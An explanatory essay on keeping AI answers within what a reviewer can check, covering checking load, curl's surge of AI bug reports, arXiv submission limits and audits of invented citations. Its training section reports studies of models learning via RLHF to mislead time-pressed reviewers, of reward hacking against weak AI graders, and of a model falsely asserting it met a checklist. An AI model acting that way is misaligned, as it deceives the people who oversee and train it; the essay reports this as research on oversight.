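# Training AI models to make no more claims than a reviewer can check

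## When does an answer hold more claims than its reviewer can check?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a long report in a minute or two. The person deciding whether to rely on it often needs much longer to check it properly. One response is to train models to make no more claims than that person can check.

Suppose a model writes a report on a town's water supply that makes 24 factual claims. Each claim takes four minutes to check, so checking them all would take 96 minutes. The official who must accept or reject the report has 30 minutes, which is enough to check seven claims, and must judge the other 17 by how plausible they look.

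### Load and capacity

A *claim* is a statement in an answer that can be true or false. The *reviewer* is the person who must decide whether to accept the answer, with limited time and knowledge. The *checking cost* of claim *i*, written $t_i$, is the time or money that this reviewer needs to settle whether the claim is true. Adding up the costs of all *n* claims gives the *checking load*, and the time or money the reviewer has for the answer is the *checking capacity*, *T*. The reviewer can check the whole answer when

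$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i \le T.$$

For the water report the left side is 96 and the right side is 30, so the load is 3.2 times the capacity.

The sum is a simplification, because two claims that rest on the same page of a source take less time to check together than separately. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a version of its fact-checking program that does less work by grouping related claims and looking up their shared evidence once. The sum also leaves out the time it takes to read the answer before any checking starts.

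You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, give much the same condition for a scientific conference. They multiply the rate at which claims arrive by the effort needed to get decisive evidence on each, then divide by the reviewing community's capacity. If this "verification pressure" is at most 1, reviewers can in principle check everything. Above 1, reviewers in the model check a share of the claims equal to 1 divided by the pressure, and judge the rest by signals that take little effort to assess, such as benchmark scores or technical-looking prose. This share is assumed rather than measured. For the water report, the share would be 31%, or about seven claims.

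Seven checks can turn up no errors even when some of the 24 claims are false. If two are false and the official picks seven at random, the chance of missing both is (17 × 16)/(24 × 23), or 49%. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, ran this kind of calculation on sets of claims whose truth they already knew. They fixed the number of checks at five and the number of false claims at two, then added true claims until the set grew from 10 to 80. The share of claims checked fell from 50% to 6.25%, and the flawed set's chance of passing rose from 22% to 88%. Their simulated checker picked at random and never made a mistake, so a person who is good at spotting suspicious claims would do better and a tired one would do worse.

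### What one check costs, and for whom

The figure of four minutes per claim is invented but plausible. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators checked claims that language models had made in answer to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Each annotator took about three minutes per claim. The answers averaged 11.3 claims and ranged from 1 to 24, so one person would need about 34 minutes to check an average answer and 72 for the largest. Checking would probably take longer in everyday use, because the annotators did not have to search for evidence. The researchers had already collected up to ten web pages for each claim.

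Other kinds of claim take far less or far more time to check. The human annotators for *MUCH* (2025), a test set for detecting false claims in several languages, checked roughly 350 claims an hour, or about one every ten seconds. A single claim in the long research reports that models now compile from the web can take hours to verify, according to Huang and colleagues, and a report may contain hundreds of claims. One claim that takes an hour uses as much of a reviewer's time as about 350 ten-second claims, so the condition adds up checking times instead of counting claims.

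The effort needed to check a claim also depends on the reviewer. A cardiologist can check the claim "this electrocardiogram shows atrial fibrillation" (an irregular heart rhythm) in a minute by looking at the tracing, but a layperson could study it all afternoon and still not know whether the claim is true. The claim is *unverifiable* for the layperson, meaning that this reviewer cannot settle it within their capacity, whether or not someone else could. Even a short answer with a single unverifiable claim holds more than its reviewer can check. An answer's checking load therefore has to be stated for a particular reviewer.

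Even specialists can't reliably check every claim in their own fields. Huang and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists claims from research reports in their fields, mixed with hidden test claims whose answers were known. Most of the test claims contained a planted error. Working without help, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. The researchers add that checking can be substantially harder even slightly outside a specialist's field. Access to sources also matters. In the Japanese study, annotators couldn't settle 29.2% of the statements using the pages supplied, although nearly every statement came with at least one page. Reviewers with access to more sources might have settled some of those.

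### Claims are not words

It is tempting to use length as a stand-in for load. Two short passages show why that can fail:

> Before planning a visit, it helps to have a clear sense of scale, so let us take the question of height first. Put as simply as possible, the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall.

> Finished in 1889, the wrought-iron Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall and has three visitor levels.

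The upper passage has 34 words and makes one factual claim. The lower one has only 16 words but makes four claims: the date, the material, the height and the number of levels. These are *atomic* claims, meaning they are split as far as is useful. *Claim count* is the number of claims in an answer, and *claim density* is that number per fixed amount of text. The density is about 3 claims per 100 words in the upper passage and 25 in the lower one. A long answer can have a high count even at a low density. A 1,000-word essay with the upper passage's density would hold about 30 claims.

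In real writing, too, the number of claims need not grow in proportion to length. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a persuasion experiment in which coaching raised debaters' fact-checkable claims per conversation by 54% but their words per message by only 19%. A word limit is therefore an unreliable way to reduce a reviewer's work, because a model could meet it by cutting padding instead of claims.

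### Restoring the balance

The official could get the whole water report checked if it made fewer claims, if each claim took less time to check, or if more reviewing capacity were available. Seven claims at four minutes each would fit into the half hour, as would all 24 at 75 seconds each. Four officials could also take six claims each, at four minutes a claim, and finish in 24 minutes.

*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark in which models write feedback on proposed US regulations, suggests that models don't limit their claims by default. With no limit set, GPT-5 mini wrote a median of 46 claims per case, and the number barely depended on how many claims the public had raised, which ranged from 3 to 12,857. The researchers had to impose a claim budget when they generated the text. Cutting can go too far, since an answer with no claims needs no checking but is useless. But answers often contain claims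 that could be cut. Only a quarter of the statements that Niwa and colleagues examined, or about three per answer, directly answered the question. The rest were mostly supplementary, though some readers will want them.

A model can make a claim easier to check by supplying the evidence with it. If a clinical claim comes with an exact quotation from its source, the reviewer doesn't have to search for the passage, but still has to check that it supports the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this approach, using a model to judge claims whose quotations appeared word for word in the source. By the judge's strict standard, the quotations supported 79% of the claims from GPT-5 mini and 36% of those from the older GPT-4.1 mini.

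The capacity to check claims can come from more people, more time or better tools. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economic model of work with AI, gives an example in which machines can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% of the output gets checked.

No one has to take any of these routes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), another theoretical model, predicts that a shortage of human checking will not slow the use of AI systems much, because cost pressure pushes firms to use the output unchecked.

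### Why the balance matters in training

Like people who use a finished model, the people who rate answers during training have limited time, and their judgments shape what the model learns to write.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a basic recipe used at OpenAI. People write example answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Next, people rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now often use ratings from other AI models alongside or instead of human ratings.

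If a rater in the ranking step checks seven of the water report's 24 claims, the score depends partly on the rater's impression of the other 17. A false claim among those 17 raises the score as much as a true one if it reads equally well, and more if it makes the report look more thorough. Training then reinforces the habit that produced the false claim. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when developers optimise for human approval, the errors left in AI-written safety research are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

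*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports an experiment that supports part of this. People had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. After the model was trained against a reward model built from general user preferences, people accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%, while its accuracy barely improved. The experiment used small models and did not vary the number of claims, so it shows how training against ratings can affect reviewers who are short of time, but doesn't show the effect of extra claims.

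AI graders don't run out of time the way human reviewers do, but they miss things too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on scores from an AI grader that used a checklist. When the grader was weak, it increasingly gave credit by mistake. On medical questions, the share of newly credited checklist items that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that, in a similar set-up, one model began asserting that its answer met the checklist even when the required explanation was missing, and that the grader could reward the assertion.

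*Scalable oversight* is research on supervising AI work that people could not judge unaided. An early definition, from 2016, focused on making good use of limited human oversight in training. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) shifted the emphasis to ability, describing the problem as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". They study it through "sandwiching", in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, and the results are then checked by experts or against known answers. In one of their tasks, participants were short of time rather than ability, with five minutes to answer questions on a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. They did much better with a chatbot's help than without it, and better than the chatbot alone.

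Most of this research concerns work that is too difficult for its overseer. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think the volume of work may overwhelm people long before its difficulty does, and they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

Training a model to make no more claims than its reviewer can check is, for now, a proposal supported by related work. Preprints since mid-2025 contain no evident example of a training run that rewards this, though a company may have tried it without publishing. *Justified or Just Convincing* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower goal, explanations that help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, and calls training directly for that an open challenge. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026)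 trains a model to rewrite another model's solutions in a form that is easier to check, but leaves tests with human readers for later. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) puts a hard limit on how often an AI agent may interrupt its user with questions, which limits the demands on the user's attention but not the number of claims the agent makes.

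## Is a claim always cheaper to make than to check?

Long before chatbots existed, people complained that false claims take less work to make than to refute. In January 2013 Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, wrote on Twitter that the energy needed to refute bullshit is "an order of magnitude bigger" than the energy needed to produce it. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* just before he watched the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio attack each other on a talk show. The remark, now called Brandolini's law, became popular in 2014 after a photograph of it on one of his conference slides spread on Twitter.

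Brandolini's adage is that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude (ten times) more energy than producing it, but he had not measured this. *Brandolini's Law*, a newsletter article on the adage, calls it a general observation and suggests a weaker version that holds more widely, which is that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" a more exact meaning in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. He argued that a liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. The bullshitter can therefore skip the work of finding out. But a careless statement may still be true by luck, so a reviewer can't reject it just because its author was careless.

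Debaters can exploit this difference. In 1994 the anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined the term "Gish gallop" for the style of Duane Gish, a creationist who packed more claims into his speaking time than an opponent could answer. Suppose each side has five minutes, a claim takes 15 seconds to make and a reply takes a minute. The first debater makes 20 claims and the opponent answers five, leaving 15 unanswered, even though a reply takes only four times as long as a claim, well short of Brandolini's factor of ten.

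### When checking is the easier job

The writer Elliot Temple thinks the adage is backwards. The glossary entry *Brandolini's Law* summarises his argument that finding fault is generally easier than creating, because one decisive error refutes an idea no matter how much work went into it. The entry traces the opposite intuition to treating argument as a points system, in which an idea earns points for each consideration in its favour. An idea could then keep most of its points despite a decisive error.

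Temple's argument works well when all the parts of an idea depend on each other. A mathematical proof, for example, fails if it has one false step that nobody can repair. The claims in the water report depend less on each other. If the official finds that the figure for lead is wrong, the claim about the age of the pipes may still be right, and the official still has 23 claims to check. The official also doesn't know beforehand which claims are wrong. A true claim has no decisive error to find, so the official has to keep looking until the evidence is good enough to accept it or the half hour runs out.

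Many problems also have answers that are easier to check than to find. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but very little time to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take roughly as much work to check as to do. Wei, citing Brandolini, says that checking every statement in a factual essay may take longer than writing it. The gap can be even larger for scientific hypotheses. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but testing whether it is good for people would take years.

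Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key lets a teacher mark a competition problem in moments, and a good set of tests makes code quick to check. His "verifier's law", a generalisation from the history of AI benchmarks, holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. If the law holds, long factual answers should be among the harder things to train a model to get right.

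### Three costs

Brandolini's adage compares the effort of checking a claim, *t*, with the effort of making it without caring whether it is true, *b*. Wei's sudoku example compares *t* with the effort of finding a true answer to the question, *m*. The same claim can have a high *t/b* and a low *t/m*.

Take the number $2^{67}-1$, which has 21 digits. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

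$$2^{67}-1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287.$$

Cole reportedly said that finding the two factors took him "three years of Sundays". Checking them by long multiplication takes perhaps a quarter of an hour, so *t* is a tiny fraction of *m*. But *t* can still be far larger than *b*, because someone could write down two invented factors in ten seconds, and a sceptic without a calculator might have to do the whole multiplication to refute them. Some wrong guesses can be refuted faster. For example, if one factor ends in 3 and the other in 7, their product ends in 1, but $2^{67}-1$ ends in 7.

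History often works differently. Many people credit Voltaire with the words "I will defend to the death your right to say it". Repeating the attribution takes seconds, but refuting it from scratch could mean searching everything Voltaire wrote, which fills about 200 volumes in the Oxford edition. A historian trying to establish where the words came from would face much the same search, so here *t* is close to *m*, and both are far larger than *b*.

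The words come from Evelyn Beatrice Hall, who used them in her 1906 book *The Friends of Voltaire* to sum up Voltaire's attitude. A historian who knows this can add the page number with almost no extra effort, and the reader can then check in a few minutes where the words appear. A reader can check Cole's factors by multiplying them, but needs a reference to check a historical claim quickly. An author who never did the research has no reference to give, although a language model may invent one.

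Language models lower *b* to almost nothing, and on many tasks they lower *m* as well. If *t* stays the same, true claims that are easier to make can overload a reviewer just as easily made false ones do.

### What checking costs people

An average answer in the Japanese fact-checking study would take one person about 34 minutes to check. A chatbot can write an answer of that size in under a minute, so checking takes more than 30 times as long as writing. But annotators for *MUCH* spent ten seconds on each claim, roughly the time a person takes to type a short sentence. A person would write claims like those hardly any faster than a checker could check them. Brandolini's factor of ten is too low for the Japanese answers and too high for a person typing claims of the kind in *MUCH*.

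The security company Contrast Security made a similar comparison in dollars, quoted in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 possible security problems. Reviewing them would cost $128,000 if each took an engineer half an hour. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to make and would cost $36 to check, roughly 400 times as much. The half hour looks like an assumption, and the company sells security products, so the ratio is best read as a worked example.

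### curl and its bug reports

Daniel Stenberg, who quoted those prices, leads curl, free software for transferring data over the internet. It has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Curl is also one of the best-documented cases of reviewers falling behind. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw, and in 2025 a team of seven, most of whom worked on curl only part-time, decided which reports were right.

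From 2019, curl offered rewards of $500 to $10,000 for reports of genuine flaws, depending on severity. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a talk by Stenberg on how AI disrupted the program. Finding something to report used to take a lot of effort, which limited the number of reports, but with a chatbot it took almost none. Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing a real security flaw fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

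In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimates that each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. If one report in six is genuine, the team spends 9 to 72 hours for every real flaw it learns about. If one in 20 is genuine, it spends 30 to 240 hours. Eight reports had arrived in the week before he wrote, and some of his colleagues had only three hours a week for curl.

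Some of these reports were elaborate. One from May 2025 described an attack on curl and included output from a debugging session. The supposedly vulnerable function did not exist and the debugging session was fake, and Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it. He tried making reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters didn't work well either, because they could open new accounts. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports.

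Invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026). In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) said that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16% of them were confirmed as vulnerabilities. That share matched or exceeded the level before the flood of AI reports, and many of the other reports identified ordinary bugs. In May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that more than one report a day was arriving and that he spent almost all his days on them. His October slides add that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer.

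Brandolini's adage fits curl's troubles in 2025, when the team was refuting nonsense reports. In 2026 the reports were mostly accurate, but the team was under even more pressure because it could no longer dismiss most of them, and each confirmed flaw needed a fix and a public notice.

Among other measures, the team refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg feared a surge when reporting reopened in August, but his weekly email, *Daniel's week* for August 8, 2026, records only seven reports in the first week. When he reviewed the pause in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), it was still unknown whether it had left users exposed to attacks, though he thought it unlikely. In October the high volume returned, with about ten reports a day for several days.

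The team then decided to handle less serious flaws in public. Since October 26, reporters have had to post anything below high severity on curl's open issue tracker. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report but hopes more people will share it. The change adds reviewing capacity without reducing the load. It also gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix.

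A batch of reports that arrived on November 5 shows which parts of the work remain hard. The AI company Anthropic runs a service that scans free software for security problems, and it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers' verdicts appear in Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
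| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report described the issue backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. Only five correctly called the problem a security vulnerability, although curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as one.

"There is a bug here" is easier to check than "this bug is a security vulnerability." AI-written reports now often include a *reproducer*, a program or set of steps that triggers the bug, which a maintainer can run to see whether the bug is real. The maintainers still have to judge for themselves whether anyone would use curl in the way that triggers the bug, and whether the result could harm them. Most of the 45 reports went wrong on these questions.

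Anthropic's service sent another 25 low-severity findings in the week before December 5. *Daniel's week* for December 5, 2026 reports that the curl team put off looking at any of them until after the release of a new version, due the following Wednesday. Stenberg had already said that curl might leave the scheme if the findings stayed so trivial.

Most of this evidence comes from one project and its leader's own accounts. Curl was also unusual during 2025. Figures from HackerOne, the website that handled its reports, showed a sharp rise for curl but none for comparable projects that paid rewards. By April 2026, people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend when Stenberg asked informally.

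### Limiting volume and making authors pay

Courts limited what people could submit long before AI. In the US federal courts of appeals, a party's main written argument can run to 13,000 words unless the judges allow more. The limit was 14,000 until 2016. The committee that revises the rules had first proposed 12,500, and many appeal lawyers objected that complicated cases need the space. The limit saves the judges' time, but a lawyer who runs out of space may have to drop a good argument, and these courts generally refuse to consider an argument that a party left out of its brief.

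The research archive arXiv hosts scientific papers that usually haven't yet been through peer review. Since October 2025, its computer science section has accepted review articles, which survey a field, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference has reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Authors must send proof of acceptance, according to The Decoder, which links the rule to a flood of such papers, many written with AI. The rule shifts some of the checking from arXiv's volunteer moderators to journal and conference reviewers. Readers get good surveys later, or never see them on arXiv if no journal or conference accepts them.

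A year later, arXiv extended limits to every submitter in every field. It had received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly double the number two years before. Since October 1, each person may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once, and rejected papers count. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science enters the record now depends on moderators' time instead of on how much science people do. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors, so the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Authors can also put more claims into each paper.

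Charging authors a fee would discourage careless submissions without setting a fixed limit. People have often suggested that curl do this and refund the fee for good reports. Stenberg has resisted, partly because international payments and disputes would create more work, and partly because a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws. He told his audience in February that every way of limiting reports makes it harder to report anything.

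Reviewers can also ask authors to do more work before anyone reads the result. The essay *AI and Brandolini's Hell Loop* describes how its author did this when colleagues offered strong opinions on projects they hadn't studied. He asked them to explain their alternative in detail and supply references, and most gave up. Now they can have a chatbot write a long, plausible case, and when he points out the errors, they can have it write a reply. His request takes them little effort to meet, and he has to put more effort than before into reading the answer.

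curl's current policy goes the other way and asks reporters for a brief explanation in their own words. The project also lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at a time, whether or not they use AI, as *Daniel's week* for October 24, 2026 explains. A reproducer is a more useful demand than a long explanation, because maintainers can run it themselves. A pasted record of a debugging session is much weaker evidence, as the fake one from May 2025 showed.

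## How often do citations in AI-written text survive checking?

A reproducer gives a maintainer something to run. For most factual claims, the closest equivalent is a citation, which points the reviewer to a source. Chatbots that search the web now attach citations to much of what they write. If the citations are good, a reviewer can check more claims in the same half hour.

### Three ways a citation can fail

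Suppose the water report says that lead exceeds the legal limit in 12% of the town's homes, and cites a 2019 survey by the water company. The citation could fail in any of these ways:

- The source is *invented*: the company carried out no survey in 2019.
- The claim is *unsupported*: the survey exists, but it measured only copper.
- The claim is *partly supported*: the survey found too much lead in 12% of the homes it tested, but it tested only homes built before 1940.

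An invented source is usually the easiest citation error to catch. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in the journal Nature, Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe a check in which the reviewer follows the link or DOI (a paper's permanent identifier), then searches the web, then looks through the archive of the journal that supposedly published the work. Reviewers often find a real source at the first step but have to complete all three for an invented one. When Nature's reporters checked 100 suspicious publications by hand, they couldn't reach a conclusion about 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English.

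To check whether a source supports a claim, the reviewer has to get the source, find the relevant passage and understand it. If there is no such passage, the reviewer may have to read the whole document to be sure. This work took annotators in the Japanese study about three minutes per claim.

Partly supported claims need the most care, because the reviewer has to split them into atomic claims and compare each one with the source. In the example about lead, the metal and the percentage both match, and a hurried official would probably stop there. The official would also need some knowledge of plumbing to see why the age of the homes matters.

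### Invented sources in published research

The largest count of invented sources comes from scientific papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Their program searched for each reference's title in two open databases of scholarly work, allowing for small differences in spelling. A language model then removed references to news articles and other non-academic items, and the program looked up the rest in Google Scholar. The researchers excluded the references that had no title, about 18% of the total.

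A reference that the program can't match isn't necessarily invented. The program misreads some titles, and the databases lack some obscure journals. The researchers therefore used the period before ChatGPT as a baseline. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, and they counted only the excess over the level of November 2022, after allowing for changes in which journals people cite. These were the results for August 2025:

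| Repository | Main fields | References audited | Estimated share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and life sciences | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

The first three hold mostly papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, while the PubMed Central sample contains only papers from peer-reviewed publications. When the researchers regrouped the papers by field, the social sciences and computer science, where people use AI heavily for writing, had markedly higher rates of invented references than the other fields. Across arXiv subfields, the estimated use of AI in abstracts correlated with the rate of invented references at 0.44.

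The researchers extended the trend to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025. Almost two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they audited a random tenth of the papers and evidently scaled up the result.

The estimate depends on the assumption that nothing besides AI raised the unmatched share after 2022. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes a test of this assumption. Eight students searched the internet, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references from each of the four repositories. In every repository, the share of references that did not exist agreed with the statistical estimate, within the margin of error.

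### Why a second audit found far fewer

Also in May 2026, The Lancet published *Fabricated citations*, an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. It found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), though some were only weeks old.

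There were 56.9 invented references for every 10,000 papers. Some papers had several, so the share of papers with at least one was lower, at 1 in 277, or about 36 per 10,000.

Both audits covered PubMed Central, but their rates differ by a factor of about 20. Topaz's team checked 97.1 million references, about 39 per paper, and found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. That is about 1.3 per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues estimated 27 per 10,000 references for August 2025.

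Much of the gap probably comes from which references each team checked. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) explains that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed number and excluded the other 23%. An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so it could enter the audit only if its reference carried another paper's number. Most invented papers are therefore likely to be among the excluded references.

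The teams also guarded against different mistakes. Topaz's team had to be sure about each reference before calling it fabricated, so it put suspect references through a series of filters. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives the system's precision as 91%, meaning that about nine in ten of the references it flagged were fabricated. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team did not estimate how many fabricated references it missed. Zhao and colleagues could include doubtful cases because they estimated a total without accusing any particular paper. Their figure is the better guide to how common the problem is, while Topaz's list is more useful to an editor deciding which papers to correct.

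Neither audit can prove that AI made up a given reference. Topaz's team mentions paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as another possible cause, although the mills may use AI too.

Both audits found that papers with fabricated references usually had only a few. In Topaz's audit, 91% of these papers had only one or two. If one of a paper's 40 references is fabricated, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one-in-eight chance of picking it.

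### What search changes

The rates below 2% are for papers that people submitted under their own names, many of them written without AI. Models writing on their own do much worse. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had two early models write short literature reviews without web search. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%.

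*GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they invented between 14% and 95% of their citations. The rate was 28% for works dated 2000 and 99% for works dated 2025. This pattern is consistent with models citing from memory, because their training data contain many mentions of an old, well-known paper and few or none of a new one.

A model with web search can copy the address of a page it has just opened. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that wrote research reports using search. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 94% and 100% of the links worked, and more than 80% of the citations led to a page on the right topic. Some of the failed links were to real pages that were behind a paywall or blocked automated visitors.

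Search therefore removes most invented sources, but an answer can still misreport a real one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues (2025), who graded AI answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Legal research tools that drew on a legal database hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a database. These are shares of answers, so they can't be compared directly with shares of references.

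### Does the source support the claim?

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), the usual starting point for later work, used 1,450 queries to test four search engines that wrote answers with citations. Crowd workers read the cited pages and judged whether each gave the statement citing it full, partial or no support. Any two workers agreed on at least 82% of judgments.

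On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The first figure is lower partly because some sentences had no citation. The engines differed widely. Perplexity's citations fully supported 69% of its sentences, and YouChat's only 11%.

Human judges are slow, so later studies mostly use a language model as the judge and compare a sample of its decisions with people's. SourceCheckup, by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), used GPT-4o to judge about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to medical questions. On a sample, its decisions matched the consensus of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. When GPT-4o with web search answered the questions, about 30% of its statements lacked support from their sources, and nearly half its answers contained at least one such statement.

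Those two results suggest that failures cluster within answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of failing, an answer with five statements would have no failures only 17% of the time, but about half the answers had none. A reviewer who finds one bad citation in an answer therefore has reason to distrust the others.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) extended such tests to "deep research" agents, which run many searches and compile a long report. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The study used an AI judge whose ratings correlated only moderately with human ones, so small differences between systems may mean little.

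In a 2026 test of 11 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found results in a similar range. The cited page supported 39% of the statements from GPT-5 Mini, the lowest score, and 77% of those from Claude Opus 4.5, the highest. An AI model judged whether the page supported each statement. The researchers adjusted this judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. They mention 130 queries, but the main comparison may involve only 30, because the share of queries on which each model produced a usable report is always a multiple of one thirtieth.

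Their rules were also strict. A statement failed if the judge was uncertain, and there was no middle grade for partial support. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every earlier uncited sentence in the passage, though some models may have meant it only for the last sentence.

Citations scored higher in some other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks, on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also describes a 2026 benchmark built from real requests to Perplexity, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests used different systems, questions and marking rules, so their scores do not form a trend. Across the tests, though, working links were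 much more common than claims supported by their sources.

Human authors also misreport sources. Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled studies of medical journals, nearly all from before chatbots, and found that about 17% of statements citing another paper described it incorrectly, and about 8% were seriously wrong. The better research agents have error rates not far above these, and the worse ones have much higher rates, although nobody seems to have given agents and human authors the same test.

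### More searching, worse citations

One might expect an agent that does more research to cite more accurately. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of *tool calls*, meaning searches and page visits, that two models could make for a report:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, statements supported | Claude Opus 4.6, statements supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
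| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic throughout. The researchers suspect, but did not directly test, that a model combining many pages mixes up which fact came from which page. Whatever the cause, a reviewer who asks for a more thorough report may get more claims to check and a larger share of bad citations.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that models mix up which page supports which claim. In many cases, the page cited beside a claim did not support it, but another page cited in the same answer did. Other claims were supported only by a search result that the answer never cited. Such claims may well be true, but the reviewer has to look through the other sources to find out.

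### What gets past reviewers

Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references into the journals that later published them. An estimated 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions, even though journals employ editors and send papers to experts. Moderators at arXiv, who don't set out to audit reference lists, let through an estimated 78.8%.

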